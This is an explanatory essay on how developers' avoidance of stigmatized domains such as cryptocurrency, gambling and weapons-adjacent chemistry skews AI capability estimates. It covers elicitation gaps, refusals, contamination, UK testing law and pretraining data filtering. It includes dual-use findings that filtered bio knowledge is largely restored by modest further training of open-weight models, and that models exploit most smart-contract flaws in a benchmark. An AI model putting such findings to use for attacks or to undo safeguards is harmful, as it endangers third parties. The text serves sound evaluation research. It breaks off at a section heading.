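# How Avoiding Stigmatized Domains Distorts Estimates of What AI Models Can Do

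## The claim, and what a capability estimate is

Developers of large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and companies, customers and governments use the results to judge how much harm a model could do. The tests cover some subjects far more thoroughly than others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports ten biological evaluations, from multiple-choice questions to a two-day trial with human participants. Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of its own, saying that it prioritized biological risks, and relied on analysis by British and American government institutes.

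A developer may leave a gap like this because it has other priorities, or because it is embarrassed to be associated with the subject. Embarrassment is much harder to document. The usual examples of such subjects are cryptocurrency, gambling and chemistry close to weapons. The claim is that models become good at these subjects anyway, that people underrate their ability until someone tests it, and that assurances of harmlessness are therefore weakest in the subjects the developer avoided. Alpin Yukseloglu, a partner at the cryptocurrency investor Paradigm, made most of this case about his own industry in a podcast interview, Bankless' *AI Now Finds 70% of Smart Contract Exploits* (2026). He said AI companies avoided crypto for reasons that were "almost entirely a social thing", and their models improved at it regardless. Yukseloglu has a stake in the industry he is defending, so his account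 of other people's motives needs checking.

### From a set of tasks to an estimate

A domain is a set of tasks that share subject matter and skills, such as synthetic chemistry or the security of smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). A model's capability in a domain is what it can do there when someone makes a competent effort to draw it out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical version of this idea, in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

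That "if" is the main difficulty. A test records performance, meaning what a model did on one occasion under one set of constraints, and performance can fall well short of the underlying competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from psychology, the false-belief test, which checks whether a subject understands that somebody else can be wrong. A model that has only learned to continue text may fail because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the competence.

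So testers have to infer a capability from performances. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how. Ten governments and blocs produced this guide through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, for testers outside the AI companies. Testers first define what they want to measure and find tasks that represent it. Then they fix a protocol that specifies the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts at each task and the rules for scoring. For longer tasks they usually put the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. They run the tasks, add up a score and read transcripts to find out why the model failed. Only then do they infer something about the model's ability beyond those tasks.

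Much of the skill lies in elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The techniques in the British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* range from prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts to setups in which several copies of the model criticise one another's answers. With too little elicitation, the tester underestimates the model, but a tester who keeps adjusting prompts until the score on a fixed set of questions goes up may overestimate it, because the final prompt may work only on those questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends setting aside about 20 to 30% of the tasks until the final run.

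None of this is settled. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on its draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

### One model, five scores

An invented example shows how far the choices matter. A tester wants to know how well a model can analyse casino games and writes 100 tasks. Each gives the rules of a new game and asks for the casino's average profit per bet. The same model might produce all of these results:

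| Set-up | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Public version, plain question, one attempt | 15 |
| Helpful-only version, plain question, one attempt | 25 |
| Helpful-only version, scaffold for writing and running code, one attempt | 60 |
| Same version and scaffold, five attempts, any success counts | 78 |
| Helpful-only version, plain question, one attempt, 40 tasks swapped for published ones | 53 |

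The public version refused 40 of the tasks because they mentioned gambling. An automatic grader that checks only for the right number will count each refusal as a wrong answer. The helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse, solves ten of those 40 tasks. The ten extra points reflect a difference in willingness rather than skill.

The scaffold adds 35 points because the model can now simulate a million bets instead of working out the odds unaided. Extra attempts add 18 more. Testers call a score that allows extra attempts pass@k. It counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. A model with an independent 20% chance on each attempt will succeed at least once in five with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Pass@k is a sensible measure when the user can recognise a right answer and discard the rest, but it is misleading when a single wrong attempt ruins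 the outcome.

In the last row, the tester saved time by taking 40 tasks from a published workbook. The model's training data included the workbook and its answers, a problem known as contamination. The model recalls 38 of those 40 answers and solves 15 of the 60 new tasks, so its score doubles while its ability to analyse an unfamiliar game stays at 25%.

By the definition above, the capability is roughly 60 to 78. The 15 is a good estimate of what a casual user would get. The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and what better elicitation would have shown. The gap in the invented example is plausible. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that one real model scored about 33% on a set of programming tasks with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

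Real testers face messier versions of the same problems. When Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model that Anthropic released with Opus 4, refused part of a virology task, Anthropic used a helpful-only version for that part. On another virology task, the ordinary versions outscored the helpful-only ones, so removing refusals does not guarantee the highest score. To limit contamination, testers can use problems published after the model's training cutoff or keep their questions secret. NIST chose to keep its questions secret in a programme it announced in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

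Readers often cannot tell which row of the table a published result belongs to. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic evaluations of language models in *Frontier Lag*. They found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, disclosed whether reasoning was turned on. They argue that a capability claim stated without its settings is really a claim about a testing configuration.

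### Ruling a danger out, and ruling it in

Developers mostly want these estimates to decide whether a model has reached a given level of dangerous ability. Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of test for this. A rule-out evaluation is meant to show that a model is below that level because it fails tasks that any model at that level could do. A rule-in evaluation is meant to show that the model has reached the level. It requires stronger evidence and costs much more, because it typically involves a trial of uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-outs.

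The threshold for ruling a danger out can be lower than the threshold for ruling it in. On its long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling the danger out and a score above 80% as ruling it in, with further testing needed for scores in between. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. In the two-day trial, people who drafted a plan to acquire a biological weapon with the model's help scored 2.53 times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the most it would accept. It judged the result too close to that limit to rule the danger out, and released the model with stronger protections as a precaution.

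One genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure means little unless the tester tried hard and often. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn this into a statistical test. If a model fails every one of *n* independent trials, the tester can reject a success rate of *p₀* or more at the usual 5% level only when (1 − *p₀*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, where *p₀* is a rate that would be worrying. Ruling out a 1% success rate therefore takes 299 failures in a row, and after 20 the rate could still be almost 14%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results rested on too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them. The test also assumes good elicitation, since a refusal counts as a failure even if the model could do the task.

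Even a sound capability estimate is not an estimate of danger, and treating it as one can overstate the danger rather than understate it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares two biological studies. In one, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the work. Judging by the written protocols alone would have overestimated how much the models helped in the laboratory.

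### Who does the testing

Developers have the best access to their own models, but they also have an interest in the test results. Anthropic tries to offset this interest by having one internal team run the tests and another criticise the findings. It also hires contractors, such as the staff of the consultancy Deloitte who graded the two-day trial and spent three days questioning the models about weapons. Contractors bring expertise that a software company lacks, though the developer decides what to hire them for.

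Government institutes can see secret information that companies aren't allowed to see. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear risks and, to protect secrets, gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance. The remaining testers are independent outsiders, such as academics, non-profits and firms with a stake in some domain. A tester who does not work for the model's developer is usually called a third-party evaluator.

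Outside evaluators tend to have less access to a model than its developer does. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they can often only send questions and read outputs, with little technical information and days rather than weeks to finish. The non-profit Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders who have to wait for the public release are worse off, since safeguards can hide what the model is able to do and usage limits may prevent enough runs for a reliable result. Charnock and colleagues expect better access to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. If a developer skips a domain altogether, the only people left to test it may be outsiders with this limited access.

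### The argument in five steps

Put as an argument, the claim has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Developers leave some domains out of training, testing or both because of how association with them looks.
2. Models gain ability in those domains anyway.
3. Without tests, developers and the public hold too low an estimate of that ability.
4. Later tests, often at the prompting of outsiders, reveal the difference.
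5. So a judgment that a model is not dangerous is least reliable in the domains its developer avoided.

Premise 1 is false if developers train and test in these domains as much as in comparable ones, or if they avoid these domains for reasons unrelated to appearances. For chemistry, Anthropic gave its priorities as the reason, and for crypto, a Bankless host suggested legal liability.

Premise 2 is false if models turn out to be weak in the avoided domains even after competent elicitation. Premise 3 is the easiest to take for granted. A missing test gives no estimate, so the premise requires people to treat the missing result as a low score. It is false if they instead judge the untested domain correctly from neighbouring ones, or assume the worst and overrate the model.

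Premise 4 is false if first tests in avoided domains mostly find what informed people already expected, or less. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper on elicitation methods, gives the premise some general support by referring to numerous cases in which people drew unsuspected abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. But a high score on a late test doesn't by itself show that people had overlooked an ability. Paradigm's *Introducing EVMbench* reports that while Paradigm and OpenAI were working on a test of smart-contract security, the best models went from exploiting under 20% of the critical flaws to over 70%. The higher figure belongs to a newer model, so some of the rise, and possibly all of it, is progress between models rather than overlooked ability in the old one.

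The conclusion matters because companies use test results to argue that their models are safe. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), these arguments often assume that a model probably cannot cause harm with a capability it does not demonstrate in testing. Lawrence Chan of the evaluation non-profit METR similarly says in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that companies implicitly rely on low scores to justify safety. In an avoided domain, there may be no score. However, the four premises do not quite show that estimates in avoided domains are the "least reliable", which is a comparison with other domains. If a developer tested a domain badly, with too few trials and a model that kept refusing, people could be just as wrong about the model's capabilities and much more confident.

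## What it means to avoid a domain, and why developers do it

The first premise is that developers leave some domains out of training or testing because association with them looks bad. This combines a claim about what developers do with a guess about why they do it, and the two need different evidence. The claim about what they do is itself ambiguous, because "avoiding" a domain can mean at least four things.

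### Four kinds of avoidance

Training avoidance means that a developer leaves a domain's data or practice tasks out of training. Yukseloglu described a mild form of it in the Bankless interview. When he began working on AI and smart contracts, he said, the models were "so good at Python and so bad at Solidity", the main programming language for contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. He expected to have to collect data from the crypto industry and give it to the AI companies. He did not claim that anyone had deleted crypto from the training data, and the problem he described is closer to a shortage of practice tasks. Developers gather public text and code in bulk, so they have to take some step to keep a subject out. But somebody has to build practice tasks, so a subject that nobody thinks of gets none.

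Evaluation avoidance means that a developer does not test its model in a domain, regardless of what the model was trained on. For example, Anthropic decided not to run its own chemical evaluations on Claude Opus 4. Skipping these tests did not remove any chemistry the model had learned from textbooks.

A developer or its partners can also run a test and withhold the result, as the US government largely does with its nuclear-related tests of Anthropic's models. Outsiders can easily confuse this with evaluation avoidance, but the testers know the result, so they may have an accurate estimate even when the public doesn't.

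Finally, a developer can forbid users to work in a domain, or train the model to refuse. Bans often come with heavy testing, as they did for biology with Opus 4. In crypto, by contrast, anyone could ask ChatGPT to look for a bug in a smart contract, but few tests measured how well it did so.

Each of the four forms of avoidance can occur alone. Suppose one company removes betting sites from its training data but still tests its model on casino games, publishes the score and lets customers use the model to calculate odds. A second trains on betting data and lets customers use its model for gambling, but never tests it on gambling tasks. A third trains, tests and allows such use, but doesn't publish its scores. A fourth trains, tests and publishes, but bans gambling in its terms of use. All four companies might say they "stay away from gambling", but only the second wouldn't know how well its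 model performs.

### Six motives, and how to tell them apart

Reputation is one of at least six reasons a developer might have. Each would leave somewhat different traces.

| Motive | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Reputation | The developer avoids an embarrassing subject but works on a respectable one that needs the same skills and carries similar risks |
| Legal liability | Avoidance differs between countries, or ends when the law changes |
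| Secrecy law | The developer leaves the tests to officials with security clearance |
| Fear of spreading hazardous information | The developer tests in private and withholds the most dangerous details |
| No in-house experts | Obscure but respectable subjects have the same gap, and it closes when an expert arrives |
| Ordinary priorities | The gaps follow the developer's own estimates of harm or revenue |

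For outsiders, the most useful evidence that a developer avoids a subject because of stigma would come from comparing it with an unstigmatized subject that requires similar skills. Pricing a casino game and pricing an insurance policy, for example, both require calculating probabilities and expected payouts. If a developer had several tests of insurance mathematics and none of casino mathematics, a lack of expertise would be a poor explanation. Liability might still explain the gap, since gambling has its own laws, so a convincing pair would also need to carry similar legal risk. An internal message rejecting a proposed test because of how it would look would settle the question much faster.

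The motives also reinforce one another. Yukseloglu said that few crypto people, if any, work in the AI companies. If stigma keeps them from being hired or from applying, the companies will lack experts, nobody will propose a crypto test, and the gap will look like only a shortage of expertise. Similarly, people who find a subject distasteful may rank it low on a list of priorities without acknowledging their distaste, even to themselves.

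If a shortage of experts and a low priority both count as hidden effects of stigma, the reputational explanation will fit almost any gap. That makes it hard to refute, which is a reason to be wary of it. A fair version has to predict something that the other motives do not, such as a gap between two subjects that differ in little except respectability.

### The testimony from crypto

Yukseloglu gave the most direct testimony about stigma when he told Bankless in March 2026 that crypto had been "very stigmatized" among the AI companies, and also "illegible", meaning that people there found it hard to understand. In his account, the gap between crypto's best people and its typical ones is unusually wide, so outsiders who don't know the best ones see only scams. AI researchers also see people they don't respect become very rich. As a result, he said, anything that touches crypto is "tarnished"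 in the AI world, and researchers keep their distance.

Yukseloglu also made an economic argument. AI companies badly need tests that a computer can mark and that measure something worth money. Smart-contract security meets both requirements, because a program can check whether an attack drained the funds. He therefore found it "kind of absurd" that the companies had not already pushed for crypto tests, and said it took Paradigm "pushing a little bit of our weight around" to get one built with OpenAI. He suggests that the companies must have had a reason to pass up something so valuable, and that the reason was embarrassment.

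The host who instead suggested legal liability had heard from another crypto investor that a company might be blamed if it trained a model on crypto data and the model exploited a bug. The host also mentioned the developer of the AI agent OpenClaw, who came to see crypto as shady after people launched speculative coins around his project. This is a plausible example of how the stigma forms, but the account is second-hand and concerns one developer's experience rather than a company's decision about testing.

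Both investors have money in crypto, and both explanations suit them. If embarrassment or lawyers kept the AI companies away, then crypto is a good subject that outsiders wrongly neglected. Yukseloglu said as much when he described the stigma as an advantage for investors like him, who could buy what others dismissed. Both explanations leave out the possibility that the companies considered crypto and thought other work mattered more. The argument that they passed up something valuable depends on how much crypto tests were worth to an AI company, and a crypto investor is likely to estimate that value highly.

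Still, Yukseloglu is better placed than most outsiders. He worked with OpenAI on the test and tried to interest AI companies in the subject, so he presumably heard some of their objections. He also concedes that much of what outsiders see of his own industry is fraud.

EVMbench is evidence against the strongest versions of the liability and reputation explanations. OpenAI put its name to this public measurement of how well its models can steal money from smart contracts. A company with an overriding fear of liability would be unlikely to publicize that, and a company that refused any association with crypto would not have taken part. It is still possible that OpenAI had milder reputational concerns until a well-known partner made the subject respectable enough, or that it simply lacked experts until Paradigm supplied them.

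Both investors were also outsiders to the AI companies they described. Someone who had chosen a company's training data or planned its tests could say whether anyone proposed a crypto test and, if so, why colleagues turned it down. That account would be much stronger evidence than the impressions of people who wanted the test to exist. Without it, the interview is decent evidence that crypto received little attention, but weak evidence of why.

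Interviews with scientists show that a group can avoid a subject without anyone being told to, which suggests why a social motive might leave few documents behind. For *Forbidden Knowledge* (2005), Kempner, Perlis and Merz interviewed 41 researchers at American universities about subjects they felt unable to study. Informal pressure affected them more than formal rules did, and some learned of an unwritten rule only when they broke it and editors, activists or colleagues objected. The comparison is imperfect because AI companies answer to different people than academics do.

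### The economics of not looking

A company may also have a financial reason not to test, even in a subject without stigma. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) analysed firms that can pay to learn how risky their products are. They compared a rule that makes firms disclose what they learn with one that lets them keep it private. Mandatory disclosure is better for consumers given what firms already know, but firms learn more when they are free to withhold bad news.

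A small invented example shows why. A product is worth 100 to a customer. Half of all products are safe, and the other half cause an expected 60 of harm. The firm pays no compensation, so customers will pay 100 minus the harm they expect. That is 100 for a product they know to be safe, 40 for one they know to be risky and 70 for one that nobody has tested. Testing costs half the firms 5 and the other half 50, and at 50 it is never worthwhile.

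Suppose first that firms must publish their results. If a firm with a cheap test runs it, the firm gets 100 half the time and 40 half the time, an average of 70. Subtracting the test's cost of 5 leaves 65. The firm would get 70 without testing, so it does not test.

Firms may now keep quiet about what their tests find. Out of every four firms, two cannot afford to test, one tests and announces that its product is safe, and one tests, finds a danger and says nothing. Customers cannot distinguish the three silent firms, whose products cause an average harm of 40, so customers pay each of them 60. A firm with a cheap test can therefore expect 100 or 60 with equal chance, which averages 75 after the cost of the test, compared with 60 if it doesn't test.

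| Rule | Income if the firm tests | Income if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Must publish results, no liability | 65 | 70 |
| May keep quiet, no liability | 75 | 60 |
| Pays for all harm, whether or not it must publish | 65 | 70 |

In the last row, the firm is strictly liable, so it pays for all harm regardless of fault. Customers pay the full 100 because they know they will be compensated, so the firm gains nothing by announcing a result. In their working paper, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) likewise found that the two disclosure rules are equivalent under strict liability but still differ under ordinary negligence. They also found that letting firms keep quiet could leave society better off overall, because firms would discover and announce more good news, which benefits consumers.

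The example can also include embarrassment. Under the rule that allows silence, testing gains the firm 15. If people would think worse of a company merely for testing in a domain, and that would cost it more than 15, it will not test. When no competitor tests either, customers don't treat silence as a bad sign, and they pay 70 for a silent firm's product. A lone tester then gains only 10. An embarrassment that costs 12 would therefore stop every firm from testing if none had started, but it would stop no one if all the firms with cheap tests were already testing. A modest stigma could thus keep a whole industry out of a domain, and one respectable test could end the avoidance.

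The example leaves out the possibility that a company could fix a risky product. If the repair cost 20, the company would have an equal chance of getting 100 or 80, even if it had to disclose the test result. After paying for the test, it would average 85, more than the 70 it would get by not testing. AI developers can often respond to a dangerous result by adding safeguards, so the argument for not testing is strongest where safeguards are expensive or work badly.

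It also assumes that customers bear the harm. The victims of a chemical attack or a drained smart contract may never have bought anything from the developer, and in that case its customers have little reason to care about the risk. If the developer isn't liable either, it would gain nothing by testing. A high score for finding flaws would even attract customers to a smart-contract auditing tool, although the same skill helps thieves.

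The law could give developers a financial reason to test. If a court treats failure to test for a foreseeable danger as negligence, a developer that does not test faces expected damages of 30 in the example, while testing, and repairing the product when necessary, costs an average of 15. But a company is most likely to persuade a court that a danger was unforeseeable when nobody has tested for it. A company that tested, found the danger and released the product anyway would have created evidence for the plaintiff to use against it.

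Developers could avoid a domain for these reasons even if it carried no stigma. A missing test in a disreputable domain may come from the same calculation a company makes about any product risk, so the gap alone is poor evidence for the first premise.

### When the test itself is a crime

In some domains, the law directly prevents testing. It is illegal in Britain to create or possess child sexual abuse images, including ones made with AI. A tester who asks an image model for such a picture and gets one may have committed an offence. A refusal is safer for the tester but shows only that the safeguard worked on that attempt.

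In November 2025 the government set out to change this. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested what a model could produce. The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), stated more flatly that developers could not carry out the tests. Hanson's wording suggests that some companies may have had a choice. A company that faces a legal risk may decide to take it, and its decision could depend on how it expects the public to react.

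The Crime and Policing Bill already contained a power to authorise tests for abuse images. The November amendments widened it to cover advice on grooming, extreme pornography and intimate images of people who had not consented. In a House of Lords debate on 27 November, a speaker in favour said that a legal defence for testers would help companies understand their models' capabilities and "design out harmful outputs" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

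The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences. The testers may investigate whether a tool was built or adapted to create illegal material, or could be used to create it. The regulations may set fees, fines for breaches and conditions on an authorisation. The government said testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online. It also promised a group of experts to design safeguards against leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing.

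Section 111 has been in force since 29 June 2026, but a tester is protected only once the Secretary of State has made the regulations and granted an authorisation. The section also does not require any developer to test. When the government announced the plan, BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted it to go further.

Even without lawful tests, people knew that some image models could produce abuse material, because offenders had already used them to do so. The Internet Watch Foundation acted on 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. It identified 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, according to a government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Offenders' output is much weaker evidence of whether a particular new model can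 produce such material, especially before its release, because offenders often retrain ordinary models for the purpose.

Two offences in the same Act could give companies opposite incentives to check what a model can do. Section 72, which was not yet in force in August 2026, covers tools made or adapted to generate child abuse images. Someone who possesses or supplies such a tool has a defence if they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. According to the factsheet, the offence is not aimed at ordinary AI developers, but a website that hosts other people's models might avoid examining them closely to preserve this defence. Section 99, in force since June, covers tools for making fake intimate images and gives a maker or supplier a defence if they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the tool's use without the consent of the person shown. A company would struggle to prove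 this if it had not checked whether its safeguards worked.

How developers respond to the testing power could eventually show whether they avoid testing because of the law or because of their reputations. If the law was mainly what held them back, they should apply for authorisation once they can. If charities apply and developers don't, the reason may be the fees, the paperwork and the strain on staff, but it may also be that developers don't want to appear on a public list of companies testing for this material.

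## Whether a model can be good at what it was not trained on

If models were always bad at whatever their developers left out of training, avoidance would do little harm to capability estimates, because people would correctly assume that a model was weak in the missing domain. So the claim depends on its second premise, that models gain ability in avoided domains anyway.

When a developer leaves a domain out of training, a skill in that domain may be absent, present through transfer, or nearly present. If it is absent, the model fails even with good prompts, tools and moderate help. If it is present through transfer, the model learned it from training in other domains and can use it straight away. If it is nearly present, the model fails unaided but succeeds after a little further training or once somebody supplies the right documents.

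Suppose a developer removes every document about Lisp, an old and now uncommon programming language, from a model's training data but keeps documents about other languages. If someone shows the model a short Lisp program and explains what it should compute, the model may notice that the program adds up the wrong column, because that mistake looks much the same in any language. If someone asks for the name of a function in an obscure Lisp library, the model will probably guess wrong until it gets the manual. If the answer is a trick that a few Lisp programmers learned from experience and never wrote down, the manual won't help. All three cases can occur in one domain, so "is the model good at Lisp?" may have no single answer.

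Skills that a model nearly has are the hardest to judge. Competent elicitation may include further training, but enough training will teach a model almost anything, and there is no sharp line between uncovering an ability and adding one. A practical test is to compare the extra training with the original training. If a tiny fraction of the original effort is enough, leaving the skill out of the original training is a weak barrier, whether the extra training uncovered the skill or added it. The barrier is weakest when the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that define it, because anyone can then train it further.

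### Why some skills carry over

A language model learns by predicting text, and it uses the same internal machinery whatever the subject. Planning, keeping track of quantities and following an argument help it predict text in thousands of subjects. If a developer removes one of those subjects from the training data, the model still gets nearly all of its practice in these skills.

Rare facts transfer poorly. A drug's dose may appear in only a handful of documents, and a model cannot work it out from the rest of its training data. Hands-on knowledge, such as how an experiment looks when it is starting to go wrong, transfers least. But people seldom write such things down, so a model trained on everything might lack this knowledge too, and in that case leaving the domain out of the training data makes little difference.

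It is also hard to leave a subject out of the training data completely, because removing every document on it can leave traces in other documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents. Some of those documents happened to quote a little French, and the researchers could still get basic French out of the model.

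### Removing a domain on purpose

The best evidence comes from researchers who trained two versions of a model, one with a domain in its training data and one without. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this for biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size) and were trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The stricter filter discarded any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which removed about 8% of the main training set. A less strict version sent those documents to a second program, which restored the harmless ones.

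O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on harmless multiple-choice questions that stand in for weapons knowledge. A model can score 46% on the public version of this test without using such knowledge, by always picking the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judges each answer separately and cannot compare the options.

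| Test | Unfiltered model | Four filtered models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, options shown together | 43.0% | 34.0–36.8% | 25% |
| Biology, each answer judged separately | 36.3% | 24.4–26.8% | 25% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2–44.8% | 25% |

The filtered models kept between half and two-thirds of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing when they could compare the answer options, but almost none of it when they could not. Some of the margin they kept was therefore probably due to skill at taking tests. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on deliberately false biology, which often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them. They suspect that the false documents taught the models enough of the vocabulary to exploit patterns in the questions.

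However, the filtered models could still read a biology paper, and did well when given a passage that contained the answer they hadn't learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it without a model, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring if the model can search on its own and combine hundreds of papers that its user would struggle to follow.

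Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's experiment. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a model they describe only as "medium" in size. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly, while accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin over chance. But that margin was small to begin with, so the experiment is a weak test of what filtering can do.

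Chen and colleagues compared several programs for spotting harmful documents on sample documents written by other models. The program that did best on those samples did badly on real data, and when they added it as a second check, the filtered model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one. A developer could therefore easily believe that it had removed a domain when it had not.

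Rathi and Radford tried finer filtering, with medicine as a harmless example. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data from which they had tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. One filter dropped whole documents, and the other removed only medical words and phrases. The largest filtered models scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Performance in other subjects fell little or not at all.

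To measure the loss, Rathi and Radford estimated how much computing power an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For the largest model, it was about one-thirtieth of the full amount when whole documents were removed, and about one seven-thousandth when individual words were removed. The difference suggests that models learn a great deal from small amounts of medical text in documents about other things. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some of the words, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective.

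Medicine is full of specialised facts, but some domains have few. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) includes one such domain in its tests of small models, of 26 million parameters, trained on children's stories sorted into 48 topics. A model that had seen no stories from the topic of deadlines and time limits predicted them as well as a model trained on all the topics did after 65% of its training. On a similar measure, the figure for medicine was one seven-thousandth. The gap is very large, though the models and filters differed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. A story about a deadline is mostly an ordinary story, and the model had already learned to predict ordinary stories from the other topics.

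Roland and colleagues were mainly developing a way to store each sensitive domain in a removable part of a model. Their main experiment used models of 800 million parameters and four domains, virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, each of which made up about 0.25% of the training text. They then compared models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters trained with and without the sensitive material. As model size increased, the models trained without it fell further behind the others in the missing domains but stayed close to them in everything else.

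All these experiments measured how well models answered questions or predicted text. None tested a model on a long task with tools and repeated attempts, which would depend more on planning and coding than on recall. The results therefore probably overstate how effective omission would be for that kind of work. The models tested are also much smaller than leading commercial ones, whose training data outsiders cannot inspect. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the big companies could filter in this way "and who knows if they do it". OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data for a model whose weights it published.

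### Biological models without viruses

Developers have also left a domain out of the training data for models that scientists use. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute and its partners, learned from about 9 trillion base pairs of DNA instead of text. Its makers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article on governing such models, the exclusion made Evo 2 worse at predicting the behaviour of human viruses.

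Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how lasting the effect was. They compared predictions about viral mutations from the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 with laboratory measurements and found an average correlation of 0.034, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. After modest further training on the excluded kind of data, the model performed nearly as well as ESM-2, a protein model whose makers had not excluded these viruses. The improvement carried over easily to close relatives of the viruses in the new data but hardly at all to more distant groups.

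Evo 2 had some of the ability before any further training. Wei and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to Evo 2's internal signals, and it predicted the effects of mutations about as well as ESM-2 did. Because the statistical model learned from measured examples, this does not mean that Evo 2 already had the finished skill. But Evo 2's internal signals contained useful information that was missing from its ordinary output, so the skill is a good example of one that was nearly present.

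Nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2, and ESM-2 is an imperfect substitute because it works on proteins rather than DNA. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by training matched pairs of protein models, one with viral proteins in its training data and one without, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*).

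Their results come closest to a direct measurement of transfer. The correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, and by 0.071 from the smallest to the largest filtered model. The filtered models, which were trained on no viral proteins, therefore improved about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, although the uncertainty is wide (13 to 60%). On other proteins, they improved 99% as much.

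Several of these papers report that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, meaning that the gap between the filtered and unfiltered versions widens. The filtered version can still improve while this happens. The gap is the right measure of whether omission holds a model back, but the filtered model's own capability matters more when judging whether it might be dangerous.

The losses were also uneven. Most of the largest model's loss came from a single family of viruses, the one that unfiltered models had handled best. The filter made almost no difference for some other families. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some families, the models mostly performed as well as before on the rest, so training on one family had done little to help with the others.

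Further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance at every model size. This took only a small fraction of the original training effort, though larger models needed more. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard, although they trained each model only once and measured prediction rather than the ability to cause harm.

Text models may be somewhat harder to restore. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood more than ten times as much further training as models with earlier safeguards, though O'Brien and colleagues concede that this was still not much. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training material. That could be very difficult for weapons research, but it would hardly be difficult for gambling or cryptocurrency, where most of the material is public.

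### An older case: image models and human bodies

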